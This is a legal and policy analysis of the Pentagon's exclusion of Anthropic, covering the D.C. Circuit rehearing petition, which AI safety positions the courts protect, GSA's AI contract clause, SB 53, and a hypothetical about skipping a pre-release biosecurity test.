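On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either by the same three judges or by the full court (en banc). Anthropic argues that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). It also argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required, that the evidence of retaliation is straightforward, and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedent and with Lin's decision.

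Full-court rehearings are rare, and a majority of the active judges must vote for one. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court will probably grant one, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but Democratic presidents appointed most of the court's active judges, and the panel was divided on a question that affects every technology company that sells to the military. Morse does not predict that Anthropic would win the rehearing, and judges who reject the majority's definition of "manipulate" might still hesitate to overrule the Pentagon about a system it uses in war.

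As of early December 2026, the full court does not appear to have acted on the petition. If it takes the case, it will normally set aside the September judgment while it decides. The Pentagon's exclusion would continue unless the judges also suspended the exclusion, which the panel refused to do in April. At both sides' request, the Ninth Circuit has put the government's appeal against Lin's first injunction on hold until the court in Washington rules.

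## Which AI safety positions the precedents protect

The two courts that ruled on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic disagreed about the government's motive, but both held that the First Amendment protects a developer's public arguments about AI safety. A developer can also act on safety without arguing publicly, by forbidding customers certain uses, requiring its staff to test a model before release, or training the model to refuse some requests. Officials can pressure a developer over any of these, and the law protects some much better than others.

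| Safety position | Closest precedent | Likely lever | Legal protection | Visibility of a retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public advocacy, such as endorsing a state law | The orders against Perkins Coie and the other firms | Lost contracts, investigations, attacks that frighten customers | Strong | High for a reversal, low for silence |
| Usage restrictions in contracts | Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon | Ending the contract, a supply chain risk designation | Weak; a company may decline to sell but cannot make the government buy | High if the terms are public, low if the contract is classified |
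| Internal rules on testing and release | Columbia's promises on discipline and hiring; Skydance's promises to the FCC | Export orders, or a contract offered in return | Little from the Constitution, some from state and European law | Low |
| Trained behaviour of models | The FCC's interest in how CBS edits and reports the news | Purchasing standards | Weak for the government's version, untested for the public one | Moderate for public models, very low for classified ones |

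### Why advocacy is safer than a contract term

Anthropic's retaliation claim failed in the D.C. Circuit only because the company had not shown that its advocacy caused its exclusion. The majority accepted that the advocacy was protected and that the exclusion was serious enough to support such a claim, according to the passages in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). But the judges noted that the Pentagon had hired Anthropic despite its campaigning. It also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons.

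This reasoning weakens the case of any developer with a long record of campaigning, because the longer the government tolerates the campaign, the easier it is to argue that a later punishment had some other cause. A developer that endorsed a state law, refused no contract term and then lost its federal work would have a much stronger claim, much like Perkins Coie's, because officials could not point to a commercial dispute.

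The protection also depends on how careful officials are with their wording. Judge Lin distinguished Anthropic's case from a 2026 Ninth Circuit case in which a federal employees' union challenged an executive order as retaliation. That order contained no hostile language and had a plausible security purpose, so the Ninth Circuit gave little weight to hostile remarks in the talking points issued with it. A future administration could punish a developer in similarly neutral language. When Lin's court asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

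Silence is harder to notice than a reversal, and harder to challenge in court. People in the field would have noticed if Anthropic had withdrawn its support for California's SB 53. If a developer just stops endorsing bills, a court has nothing to examine, as with the economists who stopped writing about topics on the government's list.

Contract terms have the weakest protection because the government is the customer. Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, so it can lawfully drop a developer that insists on a restriction. The disagreement over terms also gives officials a lawful explanation for later actions against the developer, which can weaken the company's claim that they were punishing its speech.

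Civilian agencies have also limited such terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, issued a standard clause for buying AI that took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause overrides a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A developer can no longer count on its standard click-through usage policy in these contracts.

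### Why changes to internal rules rarely reach a court

To challenge government pressure in court, someone must have been harmed by it and be willing to sue. A developer that gives in and loosens a testing rule does not want to sue the agency it has just satisfied. Its customers may never hear of the change and would struggle to show that it harmed them. Skydance's promises about CBS went unchallenged in court for the same reason.

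Employees are the most likely exception. Unions at the University of California won a court order because fear had led their members to change what they taught and researched. Safety researchers at an AI company could try a similar claim, but they would have to show that officials caused a change that restricted their own speech. Most would probably find it easier to resign.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise about pausing training. Outsiders could debate the change only because the company had published the promise.

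California's SB 53 makes it harder for large AI developers to change their safety frameworks in secret, because they must publish material changes within 30 days, with a justification. It also allows fines for developers that break their own frameworks. The law doesn't set a standard for how demanding a framework must be, so a cautious lawyer may draft one that commits the developer to little. Developers can also leave informal pressure from federal officials out of the published justification.

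### What the government can ask of a model's training

Training is the most effective way to limit what a military user does with a model. According to Lin's order, Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways: it trains the model to follow human values, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and makes users agree to a usage policy. In the national security version, the monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and the usage policy is only a promise. Therefore, only training could make the model refuse a request.

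The D.C. Circuit counted this against Anthropic, because the company can change the model's behaviour in each new version. A developer that puts its limits into the model may therefore look riskier to the Pentagon than one that only writes them into a contract. Lin gave more weight to the fact that the Pentagon tests every new version before installing it.

The GSA's clause, which applies across the civilian government, has some influence over how models are trained. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to design and train a model so that it answers factual questions accurately and admits uncertainty. The government may run automated tests for bias, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend the model at any time. Most of these terms are reasonable for a buyer,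 but the open-ended list of factors is worrying because a future official could add one that amounts to a political test.

The clause also shows that the government often wants guardrails. If a contractor makes a material change that weakens them, it must tell the government within seven days. A developer under pressure from one agency to loosen a model could point out that the government's own purchasing rules require it to report such a change.

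A demand to change the public version of a model would be much easier to challenge. Under the Supreme Court's ruling on HIV funding, the government may specify what it pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say elsewhere. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to display as the company's own expression. Courts have not settled whether training a chatbot is also expression. Researchers can ask a public model the same questions before and after an update, although they cannot tell from a changed answer who asked for the change.

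### Where AI developers are more exposed than the other institutions

Judges defer more to the government on military technology than on almost anything in the earlier cases. CCIA quotes the D.C. Circuit saying that national security assessments call for "more deference". Lin answered that deference does not mean giving up the judge's role, and she found that the wide ban had little to do with security. Both approaches leave the government much freedom over what the military buys. A law firm that writes contracts for a shipping company can avoid disputes over national security much more easily than a developer whose model finds software vulnerabilities.

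Developers also have rivals ready to replace them. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Other universities could not quickly take over a half-finished cancer study from Harvard, but OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement within hours.

AI developers are also vulnerable because they depend on chips. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that Hegseth's post to contractors, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from a supplier of chips it needs to survive. It also noted that the formal order might be much narrower, and it was. Permits are a smaller worry, because states and utilities control most of what a data centre needs.

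A stock market listing also makes refusal harder. Law firms have no outside shareholders, but investors in a listed developer can sell their shares as soon as a hostile post appears. They can also sue the directors, as an Intel shareholder has done over that company's deal with the government. According to Dujmovic in *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, investors were reportedly discussing a valuation for Anthropic of more than $2 trillion by August 2026, based on the company's projection of $190–200 billion in revenue for 2028. A price that depends so heavily on future growth could fall sharply if officials blocked a major product.

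Under the structure in Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, public investors could not vote out directors for refusing a government demand. A trust elects most of the board, and a company belonging to the founders casts 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else, Fortune reported. But many employees at technology companies hold stock, so a falling share price could still weaken their support for a refusal.

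### Where they are better placed

Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon contract far more easily than Perkins Coie could its largest clients. The contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, roughly 0.05% of the revenue Anthropic projects for 2028. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion early in the dispute, according to Fortune's *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm*, so the later valuation would mean a more than fivefold rise in about half a year.

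That rise is weak evidence that Anthropic benefited from refusing the Pentagon, because demand for AI was growing anyway and Lin had suspended the measures most dangerous to the company within a month. The main threat was to Anthropic's sales to other companies.

Suing reduced that threat even before a judge ruled. In court, the Justice Department said the designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. It said they could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. These statements covered only the designation that Lin reviewed, and the Pentagon could still impose stricter terms. But they left customers with much less reason to drop Claude than Hegseth's post had.

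Staff can also be a source of strength. The partners who might have left Paul Weiss during its dispute mostly cared about keeping clients, which pushed the firm towards a deal, whereas a safety researcher may leave an AI company because it makes a deal. In Lin's case, 38 people who work on AI at major companies filed a brief warning that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI risks. According to Chen in *Anthropic Plays the Long Game. Big Law Plays Chicken*, they included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

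Employees have limited influence. In March 2026 Altman told OpenAI's employees that they might approve of one military operation and oppose another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that" (quoted by Techdirt). OpenAI kept its contract. Employees probably have more power when the company recruited them with a promise about safety and they believe it has broken that promise.

State and European laws can help a developer refuse the administration's demands, because the developer can truthfully say it has no choice. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, or face fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it is little help if the Pentagon wants a special version. State laws are less secure, because Trump has ordered his officials to challenge them and a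 federal statute could override them.

The government's need for good models gives a developer some bargaining power, but only for a short time. In February 2026 Hegseth wanted Claude enough to threaten to compel Anthropic to supply it. By September the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work elsewhere. A developer a few months ahead of its rivals has roughly that long to use its advantage. It may regain some influence with each new model, as the White House's interest in Mythos suggests.

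A large AI developer can probably absorb the loss of federal business better than the institutions that came under pressure in 2025, but its legal position is weaker than theirs on anything it sells to the military. A small company that depends on one defence contract has the same legal weakness and lacks the money to absorb the loss.

### Who should set the limits on military use

Chen argues that refusal is both right and profitable. In her view, the nine law firms that settled considered only the next year's profits. She thinks Anthropic gained a reputation that competitors will find hard to copy. The day after the Pentagon ended its contract with Anthropic, Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store for the first time, and more than a million people a day were reportedly signing up. Microsoft, which has billions of dollars in federal contracts, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

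The evidence shows only that Anthropic, a very successful company that got an injunction 17 days after it sued, could survive refusing. Most of the law firms that settled have also done well financially, so profit does not clearly favour either choice. Anthropic remains shut out of the Pentagon, which matters if it worked with the military to influence how the military uses AI.

Sceptics of lone refusal point out that the Pentagon still has capable models, from suppliers that accepted the "all lawful uses" terms Anthropic rejected. They argue that Anthropic gave up its place in the discussion and changed only which company the Pentagon buys from. Minevich (2026), in *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon*, noted within two weeks that OpenAI was already filling the gap.

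This argument is largely right about the contract but less so about the wider effects. OpenAI added a clause on domestic surveillance after the dispute caused public criticism. The dispute also produced two court rulings and a public record of what the Pentagon had asked for, which quiet acceptance would not have. And if Anthropic was right that Claude could not reliably run lethal weapons, changing suppliers doesn't solve that problem unless the replacement is more reliable. The government conceded to Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, which implies that a replacement would be no safer.

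Joint resistance works better when the government proposes one rule for everyone. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to a draft of the GSA's clause, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The agency then removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", which several companies had disliked, and limited some duties to subcontractors that handle government data. The companies were mostly protecting their commercial interests, but they could object openly because no single company stood out. Universities had the same advantage when they rejected the compact of October 2025.

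Many of the Pentagon's supporters object to a company setting such limits at all. Minevich writes that nobody elected Amodei and that the country does not let Lockheed decide which targets to strike. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military cannot rely on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses. The worry also applies to other suppliers. One might refuse to help defend an ally because its owner dislikes that country's politics, and voters could do nothing about it.

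This argument is strong on one point, that no company should be able to decide during an operation what the armed forces may do. Amodei said he agreed that the government makes military decisions, and Anthropic showed that it could not switch off an installed model. The remaining disagreement is over the terms of sale. The government's authority over the armed forces gives it no general right to make a company sell on particular terms, and Thayer's concession covers most of what Anthropic did. He and Anthropic still disagree about what the Pentagon may do to a company after it declines.

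Minevich also says that existing law and policy already restrict the uses Anthropic wanted to forbid. If so, the two bans would have had little practical effect, and it is puzzling that the Pentagon fought so hard to remove them. Officials may have objected to the principle. But a defence secretary can change the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and a contractual ban would matter much more after such a change. On surveillance, Amodei complained that the law had not kept up with what AI can do.

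That is the best reason for Congress to set the limits. A statute would bind every supplier, so no developer would lose business by observing it. It would also bind the next defence secretary, and members of Congress, unlike Amodei, were elected. Congress could start small, for example by amending FASCSA to say that openly stated contract terms do not make a supplier a security risk, which is how Judge Henderson reads the law.

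Congress moves slowly, and the president can veto what it passes. Members could attach limits to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to block, but they would then have to check how the military uses classified systems. For now, the secretary and his suppliers set the limits by bargaining. It seems reasonable in the meantime to let a supplier decline certain work and the Pentagon buy from someone else, without punishing the supplier in its other business.

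### An example: skipping a test to win a contract

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion is about to release a model. Under its published framework, it will first spend four weeks testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. An agency official phones to offer a $300 million contract if the company skips the test and releases the model this week.

The agency's strongest argument is that it may decide what risks to accept with its own software. If it wanted an untested copy for a secure laboratory, that would mostly concern what it was buying. But the official wants the company to release the model to everyone, which affects people outside the contract. The ruling on HIV funding warns against using government money in this way, but it concerns speech, and testing is mainly conduct. The company could argue that the agency is making it abandon a public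 commitment. A judge might reply that the company can still say whatever it likes about testing.

If the company refuses and a competitor gets the contract, the company probably has no remedy. The Supreme Court's protection for government contractors covers existing commercial relationships, and the Court has left open what a first-time bidder can claim. The company's claim becomes much stronger if the agency then tells other contractors to drop it, especially if the company has criticised the demand in public. The agency would answer, as the Pentagon did, that it was reacting to a refused term. Calling the company a supply chain risk would be harder, because a delayed release doesn't remove any function the government already has.

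If the company agrees, there may never be a court case. SB 53 would penalise it for breaking its framework, but the maximum fine is $1 million, a third of one percent of the contract's value. European law is a greater deterrent, because the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, four times the contract's value, if skipping the test left the model without a proper evaluation. The company could avoid that risk by delaying the European release until it had tested the model.

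It could also amend the framework and announce that it had "streamlined" its testing. The GSA's clause might not require a notice, since skipping a test does not by itself weaken the model's guardrails. An auditor under the White House accord might notice the skipped test and report it to the board, but the accord has no penalties. The staff who were supposed to run the test are the most likely to expose the bargain, and SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers.

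The company's best response is probably to offer the agency an early copy in a secure setting while the test continues. The June 2026 order on testing already asks developers for this kind of early access, and it should satisfy the agency if it only needs the model quickly. If the agency still insists on a public release without the test, the company should ask for the demand in writing. Perkins Coie won largely because Trump had stated his reasons in writing, and an official who has to sign such a request may decide not to make it.
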